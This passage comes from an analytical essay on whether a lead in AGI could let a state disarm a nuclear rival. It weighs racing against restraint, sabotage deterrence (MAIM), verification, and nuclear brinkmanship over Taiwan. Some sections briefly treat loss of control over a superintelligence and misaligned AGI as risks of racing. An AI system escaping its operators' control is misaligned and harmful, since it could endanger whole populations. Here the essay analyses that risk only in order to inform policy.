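Pimpale acknowledges countermeasures such as nets and decoys, but expects the leader's better AI to defeat each one faster than the laggard can think of the next. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the laggard to keep up, because many countermeasures are simple and the attacker needs near certainty of success. Winter-Levy frames the disagreement as one about how fast progress in AI becomes a military advantage compared with how fast the threatened state adapts.

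The rival is exposed if D < N + A, where D is the time the leader needs to turn a breakthrough into working forces, N is the time before the rival notices, and A is the time the rival then needs to protect itself.

A missile shield does badly on this test. Pimpale thinks it would take three to five years to build and would be very hard to disguise. If D is four years, and the rival notices after six months and needs two years to respond, the rival is safe with eighteen months to spare. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its stock of warheads in response to American missile-defence plans. Covering an ocean with sensors would be just as visible.

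A sudden improvement in analysing intelligence would be harder for a rival to notice. The United States collects enormous amounts of satellite imagery and intercepted signals. If a new model could find mobile launchers in that data, D might be three months, and Chinese satellites would have nothing new to photograph. The rival might not notice for two years. If it then needed six months to respond, it would have been exposed for more than two years, mostly without knowing it. OpenAI has likewise warned that a research discovery inside a small datacenter could be essentially impossible to see from outside.

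This is the most worrying version of the premise, but better analysis can only find what existing sensors have recorded. They may pick up a truck on a road but miss a quiet submarine in deep water. Keeping the system secret avoids warning the rival, but it also makes the system harder to test, so the leading country's own president may not trust it.

A nuclear superpower can take decades to fix a serious weakness, as the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. Winter-Levy cites work by Green and Long showing that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge. The Soviets were slow to make their submarines quieter, and the submarines had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Pimpale adds that a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398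 Soviet silos. But even though the United States could often follow Soviet submarines, it never came close enough to being able to disarm the Soviet Union to try.

### How large is the American lead now?

Early in 2026, Pimpale put the American lead over China in AI at about seven months, and wrote that there was not yet a clear leader and a clear laggard. He estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead into the ability to disarm a rival. If the Americans started with a seven-month lead and took only two years, China would reach their starting level of AI less than a third of the way through. The Americans would have better AI by then too, but China would have plenty of time to work on decoys.

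Comparing public models may understate the gap between American and Chinese AI. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they have released. Chinese companies also train on the outputs of American models. An American official told Reuters that month that this was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If American companies kept their best models to themselves, Chinese companies would lose this source of help.

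The gap in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI datacenters has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, but it fits the low estimates of Huawei's chip production that Anthropic cites. A country with less computing power can have an equally clever model but run far fewer copies of it, so its weapons research would go more slowly.

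Pimpale thinks a longer race would favour China, because it has the industry to build chips and power plants, and the same industry could build missiles and decoy trucks. America's current lead therefore looks too short for a large military build-up to succeed before China responds. To make disarmament possible, the lead would have to grow from months to years or produce one of the hidden breakthroughs in intelligence analysis.

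### Has anyone put a probability on it?

None of these writers gives a numerical probability or cites an expert survey or forecast that does. Part of the reason, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is that militaries have barely begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems, so there is no evidence on which to base an empirical assessment.

The verbal estimates mostly suggest that a lead in AI is unlikely to let a state disarm a nuclear power. Fearon calls a reliable disarming strike "not likely" against a state that has arranged its forces well. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive but say a very fast takeoff could change their minds. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. Pimpale says only that AI "might" allow such a strike.

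The likelihood also depends on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* answers "Probably not" to whether America could overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could better protect its weapons while they still deterred an attack. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its position would get worse every year. Smaller nuclear powers are even easier to disarm. A country that disarmed the United States would also have to worry about the submarines of its allies Britain and France.

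A rough calculation shows why a single number would be hard to defend. Suppose the premise requires that the lead grow to several years, that costs fall far enough, that the leader can find the rival's submarines, and that the rival fails to adapt. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the probability of all four would be about 6 percent. But they aren't independent, because an intelligence explosion in one country would make all four more likely. Most of the probability therefore comes from cases where the lead becomes very large suddenly. Someone who thinks such a lead is likely should take the disarming premise seriously, while someone who expects China to stay seven months behind should give it very little weight.

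### Would a disarmed rival obey?

Pimpale says that a leader able to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons could credibly threaten to win almost any war, and that the rival might give in without a fight. But to make that threat, the leader has to reveal what it can do. A secret way of finding launchers would help in a surprise attack, but it can't be used for bargaining until the rival knows about it, and then the rival can start moving its launchers.

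The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. During those years the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on much of eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. The United States did not attack to prevent any of this. Winter-Levy says that American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and that they did not want another war or to be the aggressor.

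The comparison is imperfect because America's nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. America had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe. A leader with AGI might not face a comparable threat. The episode is better evidence about a government's willingness to use a unique weapon than about the power such a weapon gives it. The American government held one for four years while its main rival caught up, and still decided not to use it against that rival, though a different government might decide otherwise.

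Winter-Levy's other examples are Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite overwhelming technological superiority. Neither the North Vietnamese nor the Taliban had nuclear weapons. The United States could have destroyed them, but it wanted a friendly government in each country, which it could not secure by bombing or, in Afghanistan, by two decades of occupation. Both opponents cared more about the outcome and outlasted the Americans.

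Japan is the best example on the other side. It surrendered after two atomic bombs, and the occupation that followed permanently changed its constitution and politics. But Japan had already lost most of its navy and merchant shipping, the Soviet Union had just declared war on it, and the United States sent hundreds of thousands of troops. Aschenbrenner would say that robots could carry out a future occupation. That would remove one reason America left Vietnam and Afghanistan, but it would not make the population cooperate.

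How much control the leader would need over a disarmed rival depends on what the leader wants. The United States could stop a disarmed China from building superintelligence without governing the country, by bombing its datacenters and chip factories and bombing them again if China rebuilt them. Turning China into a democracy would take the kind of control that the United States failed to get in Afghanistan, over a country with more than thirty times as many people.

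## If AGI could disarm rivals, would that be a reason to race?

Suppose the disarming premise is true, and the first country with superintelligence could take away its rivals' ability to retaliate. No government would want an enemy to have that power, so racing looks like simple self-defence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant the premise and reach the opposite conclusion. They also grant that governments understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about survival, since otherwise they would have no reason to race. From these assumptions they derive three dangers:

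- A rival attacks the project before it succeeds.
- The country that builds the superintelligence loses control of it.
- The few people who command it overturn democracy at home.

A country has to get past all three to win anything worth having. If it had an independent 80 percent chance of getting past each one, it would have only about a 51 percent chance of getting past them all.

### Would a rival attack before the project succeeded?

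An American project that would take away China's ability to retaliate threatens China's survival, whatever the United States promises to do with the result. China would also have to act before the superintelligence worked, because afterward it could no longer threaten retaliation.

A rival could attack an AGI project without starting an all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons against datacentres and chip factories, and gamble that the war would stay limited. The gamble could work, because an American president might not risk a nuclear strike on New York to retaliate for an attack on a datacentre.

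Better security doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the project's work, the United States never gets its lead. If they can't, China has more reason to attack. Moving all the work to one sealed site would make spying harder, but it would also give China a single target.

The evidence that a rival would attack is weak. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, but those players weren't risking their own cities. History is more reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built large arsenals.

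Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if the other side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

### Could a country race without provoking an attack?

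Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war: the rival hasn't grasped what superintelligence could do, the leader hides its progress, or the rival expects to win.

They are too quick to dismiss the possibility of an unaware rival. They argue that if China doesn't understand superintelligence, it isn't racing to build it, so the United States has no need to race either. But China could want advanced AI for its factories and its army, and build it as fast as it can, without ever believing that AI could find its submarines. It would then be a serious competitor that wasn't frightened enough to attack. The problem for the United States, if it races, is that China is unlikely to stay unaware. The closer the American project came to success, the more evidence China would have of what it could do, and China might recognize the threat just when an attack looked most urgent.

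Secrecy is more promising than Katzke and Futerman allow. They argue that China would notice the electricity use, the construction, the supply chains and the movements of researchers. It would certainly notice the buildings, but satellite photographs don't show whether the chips in them are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that a superintelligence project would be harder to detect if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. The United States probably couldn't hide the project, but it might be able to hide how close it was to succeeding.

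A rival that expects to win has less reason to start a war. Katzke and Futerman object that this requires a dangerously close race, in which almost everything goes into speed and nothing is left of the safety buffer that a lead is supposed to provide. Even a close race may not prevent an attack. If China gave itself a 40 percent chance of winning and thought losing would be as bad as a nuclear war, it would still do better to attack if it thought an attack had less than a 60 percent chance of ending in disaster. A close race therefore restrains a rival only if the rival is quite confident of winning or thinks that finishing a little behind is survivable, and in the second case it doesn't believe the disarming premise.

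None of the three ways is impossible, so racing doesn't make war inevitable. But all of them depend on what Chinese leaders know and believe, which the United States can't control and may not be able to find out.

### Is the prize safe to hold?

An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's, so losing control of it would almost certainly be catastrophic. Katzke and Futerman argue that the premise also makes losing control more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is. If AI improved gradually, rivals would catch up or intervene, so a decisive military advantage probably requires a very rapid jump in ability. Such a jump would leave little time to develop new ways of controlling the system, and existing methods might not work on one so much more capable.

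Hendrycks and colleagues compare the AI race to the first nuclear test. Before that test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10 percent because falling behind seemed worse.

Loss of control is less of a danger in Pimpale's scenario of cheaper military hardware, but building that hardware takes years and is visible, so a rival has much longer to decide whether to attack.

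The danger to democracy comes from the small number of people who would give the orders. If superintelligence gives a country a decisive advantage over foreign armies, it also gives whoever runs the project an advantage over Congress, the courts and everyone else, which makes a coup much easier. Racing adds to the danger because it requires secrecy and leaves little time for public oversight. Katzke and Futerman think the AI would need constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders.

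These two dangers make winning less attractive, but it could still be better than losing. If an American victory carried a 20 percent chance of dictatorship and a Chinese victory made dictatorship nearly certain, an American would still want America to win. The dangers count fully against racing only if there is an alternative in which neither country builds AGI.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

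Many people who favour racing think that no such alternative exists because the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* gives payoffs for this view. With the United States and China as the players, and the American payoff first in each cell, they are:

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
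|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States should therefore race in either case, and so should China. They each end up with 2, although they would each have had 3 if both had held back.

Katzke and Futerman think the contest is really a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and a hunter who doubts the others will go after a hare. Their payoffs are:

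| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States should still race if China does, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. But if China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. Neither country has a reason to race if it trusts the other to hold back, so joint restraint can last.

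The trust dilemma differs from the prisoner's dilemma mainly in the value of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that a country wants to be safe and cares little for dominance as such. When its rival is holding back, such a country is already fairly safe, and it would be foolish to risk losing control of a superintelligence for a victory it doesn't need. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might prefer racing alone to joint restraint, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" sounds a little like that desire for dominance. But Americans who say they want to race only in self-defence have accepted that their motive is safety, and that motive makes the race a trust dilemma.

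Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma by a different path. They start from the prisoner's dilemma and make three changes:

1. They lower joint racing from 2 to 1, because it increases the risk of catastrophe.
2. They lower racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.
3. They raise joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation has benefits of its own.

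Anyone who accepts that AGI could disarm rivals has to reject the revised payoff for racing alone, since that revision rests on doubting the premise. The game is still a trust dilemma, because mutual cooperation (5) is worth more than racing alone (4), but this now depends entirely on how valuable cooperation is.

According to two RAND studies, the risks of AGI could give rivals a reason to hold back. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root added shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race and concluded that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

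### How much trust does restraint require?

Suppose joint restraint is worth 4, racing alone 3, joint racing 1 and holding back alone 0. Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Then:

- holding back is worth 4p on average
- racing is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 1 + 2p.

Holding back is better when 4p > 1 + 2p, or p > ½, so a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

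Let a be how much better joint restraint is than racing alone, and b how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race together. Restraint has the higher expected payoff when p, the probability that the rival also holds back, is greater than b / (a + b). With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, p only has to be above one-ninth. With the final payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*, it has to be above one-third, or one-half if the payoff for racing alone is raised back to 4. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that calling the race a trust dilemma doesn't settle whether a country should trust its rival.

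The disarming premise can greatly increase how much a country must trust its rival before holding back. If the only country to hold back loses its nuclear deterrent, a payoff of 0 is far too high. Changing it to −10 in the worked case raises b from 1 to 11, so the country needs to be 92 percent sure that its rival will hold back too. This is a real argument for racing, and Katzke and Futerman don't give it enough weight when they say that verification could be far from perfect.

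But the same premise makes joint racing worse, because a race invites attack and somebody may lose control. If joint racing is worth −9, b falls back to 1 and the required trust to one-half. The required trust depends on how much safer a country would be in a race than if it had trusted its rival and been wrong. A country needs to be very sure of its rival before holding back if racing would reliably protect it, but it has little to lose by trying restraint if racing would probably ruin it anyway.

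Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States should build superintelligence. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally terrible, so building is less risky. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 percent, the United States should wait.

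All these tables give a country just two choices. A government that feared for its deterrent could also build decoys, protect its command network and watch for new submarine detectors. Frelinger and Mueller recommend similar measures, such as making America's AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. These measures reduce the harm from misjudging a rival, so they make restraint easier, and they are also useful in a race.

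### Does the "suicide region" show that restraint is hopeless?

David Tan, a finance researcher, is more pessimistic about restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* he compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a country attacks first only if the prize is worth more than

V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of the attack, π is the probability that it destroys the enemy's arsenal, and D is the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't. Let I be 1 and D be 100. If the strike has an even chance of working, V\* is (1 + 50) / 0.5, or 102. If it has a 99 percent chance, V\* is (1 + 1) / 0.99, or about 2. A prize one-fiftieth the size is now enough to justify the attack. The disarming premise amounts to a claim that π is close to 1, so on this formula it would make the existing nuclear standoff far more dangerous.

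For the AGI race, Tan lets π be the probability that the AGI is aligned and D the damage to each side if it isn't. The leader pays I to deploy it, and S is the share of the prize that goes to the country that comes second. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following, and the threshold becomes V\* = I / ((1 − 2S)π). If I is 1, π is one-half and S is zero, a country will deploy AGI for any prize worth more than 2, however bad the possible catastrophe is.

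Suppose the prize is worth 50 and D is again 100. Deploying AGI is worth 25 − 50 − 1, or −26, and coming second is worth −50. A country that has to choose between them deploys, although it expects to be worse off than if no country had deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens, from 2 to 102 in the example, the suicide region.

The number 102 is the prize at which deploying AGI becomes better than nothing happening. It also appeared in the nuclear example because, when S is zero, the formula for it is identical to the one for a nuclear first strike. The two cases differ in what a country gets by waiting, which is peace in the nuclear case and its rival's AGI in the other. If waiting meant peace in both, the catastrophe would deter AGI deployment as well as a first strike. Tan acknowledges that his model begins when the race is already under way, while Abraham and colleagues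 study the choice of whether to start one. His model describes what happens after trust has failed. It doesn't refute the trust dilemma, because within the suicide region both countries would still prefer that neither deployed AGI.

The contrast with nuclear weapons also depends on setting S, the follower's share, close to zero, which Tan does because he assumes that the leader dominates every domain. If S were 0.4 in the example, the threshold would rise from 2 to 10, and if S were 0.5, no prize would be large enough to make a country go first. A follower that kept its submarines would keep its territory and its government, so its share would be well above zero. It could also do damage that fell only on the leader and so would not cancel out. The model is useful for working out what follows from the disarming premise, but it is not evidence that AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence.

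In Tan's model, a country that thinks its own AGI is likelier to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. With D at 100, a country that gives its own AGI a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 percent has a premium of 10, enough to make it deploy AGI even if the prize were worthless. Such a country moves faster the more it fears a catastrophe. American writers who trust American labs more than Chinese ones are reasoning this way, and Chinese officials may have the same confidence in Chinese labs.

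### Could sabotage take the place of a race?

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals will use force, or at least threaten it, to stop a bid for monopoly, and they hope to make this a source of stability. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a country wouldn't try to build superintelligence alone because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They describe how rivals could escalate from spying to quiet tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, missile strikes on datacentres, and finally wider hostilities. They argue that MAIM is already the default because datacentres are hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and spies could still get in.

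To keep the standoff from turning into a war, they want countries to make their escalation ladders clear, put large datacentres far from cities and let others inspect them. They expect the standoff to buy time for better verification and don't mean it to last for decades.

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three parts and gives his own probabilities:

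| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, it delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
| If it does, the US backs down | 60% |

Multiplying them gives about 25 percent. The same numbers also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, the outcome most likely to lead to a major war. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that MAIM is too unreliable to be a plan on its own.

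It might also get less reliable with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips will keep improving, so sabotage can slow AI but probably can't stop it for good. And if the leading labs learn to keep hackers and saboteurs out, missile strikes will be the only option left. China would be relying on its nuclear deterrent to limit the American response to such an attack, so it would have to act while that deterrent still worked. The closer the Americans came to a disarming capability, the stronger the pressure on China to skip the lower rungs of the escalation ladder.

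### Are treaties too easy to break?

Aschenbrenner thinks the hope for a safety treaty is fanciful. He argues in *Situational Awareness* that two governments that took AGI seriously enough to sign one would also realise that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. In a tight race, each would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would fear that the other was about to. Hunter Ash, who also defends racing, makes a similar point in a passage quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). He says that in AI "there's no mutually assured destruction", because a country can't build its own AGI in retaliation once the other side has won.

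In a trust dilemma, each side fears that the other will cheat, and better information can reduce that fear. But a government is tempted to cheat only if it thinks winning is worth the risk of losing control, and good information about its rival won't remove that temptation.

A treaty's stability also depends on how much a country could gain by cheating before anyone noticed. If a lead of a few months is decisive, inspectors have to catch a violation within weeks. But if disarming a rival takes two to five years, as Pimpale estimates, a country that discovered cheating after six months could restart its own programme and hide more of its launchers.

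Aschenbrenner's reply is therefore a good argument against a treaty signed at the last moment, when both countries are months from building a superintelligence that might develop weapons very fast. Tan agrees about the last moment, arguing that reliable monitoring would calm the early part of a race but could set off a sprint at the end, when one side sees that the other has nearly finished. The reply is a much weaker argument against a treaty signed years earlier.

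His own plan doesn't avoid the problem. He wants the United States to build a healthy lead, use some of it to work on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and would then either give in to intimidation or be defeated with acceptable losses. If China gave in, the United States would still need to check that it was keeping its word.

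### Would a rival believe the threat in time?

Another reply is that China may never be frightened enough to attack. Rendall and colleagues say that superintelligence is still only theoretical and that policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem less convinced than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. He adds that if China did threaten sabotage, Washington might think it was bluffing, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

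This reply rebuts the claim that racing will almost certainly provoke a war, and it is a serious problem for MAIM, which works only if both sides believe in it. It is a much weaker argument for racing, because a Chinese government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction is probably not rushing to build it, so the United States has more time than advocates of racing suppose. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence now, but warn that China may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold.

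The danger may also be greater if a government comes to believe late, rather than early, that AGI could disarm it. Delaney expects an intelligence explosion to take months or years, long enough for China to notice, unless there is an unexpected jump. With years of warning, a government can protest, negotiate, spy and protect its submarines, but if it learns in a single week that its deterrent may soon be useless, it has few choices left, most of them violent.

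### Can anyone verify restraint?

The strongest reply is that neither side could check whether the other was keeping an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose a race for monopoly, say a moratorium without verification would be "toothless".

Katzke and Futerman answer with research on why arms control is so rare. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but a country won't let them see enough to learn its military secrets. Agreements therefore work best when the forbidden activity looks different from civilian work and isn't mixed into the wider economy or the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous datacentres that satellites can see and that countries could keep separate from military computers.

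This is too optimistic. A company can switch the same chips from serving customers to training a new model within a day. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of a treaty, concedes that dangerous AI work is hard to tell from harmless work and that some of the proposed methods may not be feasible. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so a permanent ban that depended on counting datacentres would fail.

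A temporary limit on the largest training runs is more realistic. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China would want to cheat, and that inspections would deter three-quarters of such attempts. The chance of cheating falls to 10 percent, so the United States can be 90 percent sure that China will comply. That is well above the 50 percent it needed in the worked case, but slightly below the 92 percent it needed when holding back alone meant losing its deterrent and racing would have protected it. The reply about verification therefore succeeds only if a single undetected violation could be fatal and racing is a good defence against it.

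Poor verification also makes racing more dangerous. If American inspectors couldn't tell what was going on inside a Chinese datacentre, Chinese spies might be unable to tell how close the Americans were to a breakthrough. A government that thought it might be about to lose its nuclear deterrent would then have to decide whether to attack without knowing how close its rival was.

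## What could an AGI leader force on a rival that can still retaliate?

Suppose the United States builds AGI first and soon has subnuclear dominance, with far better drones, missiles and cyberweapons than China. Suppose also that China keeps a second strike, because enough of its submarines and mobile launchers would escape an attack to destroy American cities. What the United States could make China do depends largely on whether a war between them could stay limited, and strategists have disagreed about that since the 1960s.

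### Does a nuclear stalemate make smaller wars safer?

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that the less likely all-out nuclear war becomes, the safer it is to start a smaller war, an idea strategists now call the stability–instability paradox. If neither side can win a nuclear war and both know it, he wrote, they will be "less inhibited about initiating conventional war", and even about using a few nuclear weapons. A threat to answer a tank attack by destroying the enemy's cities isn't credible if the enemy can destroy yours in return.

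Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* traces the worry to Europe, where the Soviet Union and its allies had the stronger armies and NATO relied on the threat of American nuclear strikes against the Soviet homeland. Once the Soviets could strike back, carrying out that threat would have been suicidal, so Western strategists feared that the Soviet army could invade West Germany as if nuclear weapons did not exist.

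If Snyder is right, subnuclear dominance is very valuable, because neither side would use its nuclear weapons and the side with the better drones would win. An AGI leader could then sink its rival's navy and shut down its power grid, confident that the rival would not respond with a suicidal nuclear strike.

The opposing view is that nobody fully controls a war. A submarine captain who has lost contact with his capital might fire, or a cyberattack on a radar station might look like the start of a nuclear strike. Robert Jervis, who helped to develop the paradox, came to doubt that it made conventional war more likely. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) quotes his reasoning that an attacker could not be sure "the situation would remain under control". If so, even a small risk of escalation deters, and a crisis becomes a contest over who will tolerate more risk. In the 80,000 Hours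 interview, Winter-Levy calls this a balance of nerves, which matters more than the balance of power once both sides have nuclear weapons.

Strategists call that tolerance for risk "resolve". The political scientist Robert Powell defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of all-out nuclear war that it would run to prevail. If a state would lose L by backing down and D in a nuclear war, it should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below L / D. If L is 10 and D is 1,000, it should accept a risk of up to 1 percent.

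Military strength doesn't appear in that formula, but it still matters. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, built a model in which a state that uses more of its strength is more likely to win if the war stays limited, and also more likely to set off a nuclear war. Suppose the leader wants a prize worth 20, and nuclear war would again cost it 1,000:

| | Chance of winning if the war stays limited | Risk of nuclear war | Expected value to the leader |
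|---|---|---|---|
| Modest force | 60% | 0.2% | about 10 |
| Full force | 95% | 2% | about −1.4 |

With these numbers, the leader does better by leaving most of its superiority unused. Powell found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

Great superiority can even be self-defeating, because the more completely the leader's drones could crush a rival, the more believable the rival's nuclear threat becomes. Kurita points out that a state facing total defeat in a conventional war may have good reason to use nuclear weapons, even though it knows what will follow.

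A defender of subnuclear dominance could answer that AI would let the leader fight more precisely. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), a conventional threat can coerce a nuclear-armed rival if the challenger has a militarily effective option that doesn't cross the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. AI might be very good at supplying such options. For example, a swarm of underwater drones could wreck the propellers of a blockading fleet and kill almost nobody, which would be hard for today's navies. But the rival's government would still have to recognise the attack as limited, perhaps while its communications were failing.

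### Would a Chinese nuclear threat over Taiwan be credible?

A war over Taiwan could pass through several stages, and China would have more to lose at each successive one. The losses below are invented and assume that China would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war, but they illustrate how quickly the risk of nuclear war that China should be willing to accept could grow.

| Stage | Cost to China of backing down | Highest risk of nuclear war worth accepting |
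|---|---|---|
| The blockade fails | 10 | 1% |
| China loses the war | 100 | 10% |
| The regime is about to fall | 800 | 80% |

Suppose China first blockades Taiwan with ships to make it accept rule from Beijing. American drones escort merchant vessels through and disable any Chinese ship that gets in the way, but attack nothing on the mainland. A Chinese nuclear threat would be weak at this point, because China could call off the blockade and keep its territory, its government and the chance to try again in ten years. Carrying out the threat would risk all of that for the sake of a blockade. An American president could probably ignore the threat, but would still have to take the possibility of an accident seriously.

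China then invades, and American drones sink the invasion fleet. Tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers are dead or stranded on Taiwanese beaches. China's leaders regard Taiwan as part of their own country, and they might lose their jobs over the defeat. They could explode a nuclear weapon over the open sea or strike the American base on Guam. Either might frighten the Americans into stopping, though neither would rescue the invasion. According to the political scientists Lieber and Press, NATO similarly planned during the Cold War to use nuclear weapons to shock the Soviets into accepting a ceasefire, even if the military balance stayed the same.

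The credibility of this threat depends on what China demands. The United States might well agree to stop bombing the mainland, because it would already have saved Taiwan. It would be much less likely to hand over Taiwan just after defending it.

It also depends on what the Americans have hit. Some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The United States would want to destroy those missiles to protect its ships, but China might think that a disarming strike had begun.

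Now suppose the United States demands that the Chinese Communist Party give up power and sends drones over Beijing to hunt for its leaders. China's nuclear threat would then be about as credible as it could ever be, because those leaders would expect prison or death if they gave in. It still isn't certain that China would carry out the threat, because the order would have to pass through officers who have families, and some of them might prefer a new government to a nuclear war. But the United States would be relying on those officers to disobey, and it could lose its own cities if they didn't.

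Amodei asks whether a democracy would really use nuclear weapons against a conquering drone swarm, and the same question applies to China at this last stage. China might be bluffing, but the United States would need to be very confident of that before acting on it. If the United States valued a certain victory at 20 and a nuclear war at −1,000, it would have to be about 98 percent sure.

The AGI leader might instead advance in small steps, none of them worth a nuclear war. Suppose that, on a scale where nuclear war is a loss of 1,000 for China, losing its regime is a loss of 800, and the United States dismantles the regime in twenty steps, each a loss of 40. Resisting any one step would justify at most a 4 percent risk of nuclear war. But if every step carried that risk, the chance of a nuclear war along the way would be about 56 percent. China's leaders could also see where the steps were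 heading and resist much earlier.

The result is very different if China builds AGI first. In that scenario, Chinese drones defeat the American fleet near Taiwan, and the United States has to decide whether to threaten nuclear war. The threat would be hard to believe because neither American territory nor the American government is in danger, and China probably cares more about Taiwan than the United States does.

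This looks like Snyder's paradox, but Kurita argues that a nuclear stalemate frees a stronger attacker only if fear of nuclear retaliation was holding it back before. If American ships and the difficulty of crossing a hundred miles of sea mainly protect Taiwan today, a Chinese lead in AI would threaten the island whether or not the paradox is true. America's submarines would do much more to protect California than Taiwan.

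### Do nuclear-armed rivals fight more small wars?

If Snyder is right, countries should fight more small wars once both have nuclear weapons. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) supports this. It compared pairs of countries and found that when both had nuclear weapons, they were much less likely to fight a war but took more risks in minor disputes.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used what they considered better methods, including accounting for whether two countries had fought before. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries were not significantly less likely to go to war, and were neither more nor less belligerent at low levels of conflict. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, a figure that no realistic amount of history could support.

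The main problem is that there are so few relevant cases. Bailo and Goldsmith count 44 pairs of nuclear-armed countries between 1954 and 2010, 25 of which had no military conflict. Britain and France are one such pair, and their peace has little to do with mutual assured destruction. They compare the nuclear-armed pairs with 13,813 pairs in which neither country had nuclear weapons. Most of those, like Tanzania and Turkey, had no reason to fight.

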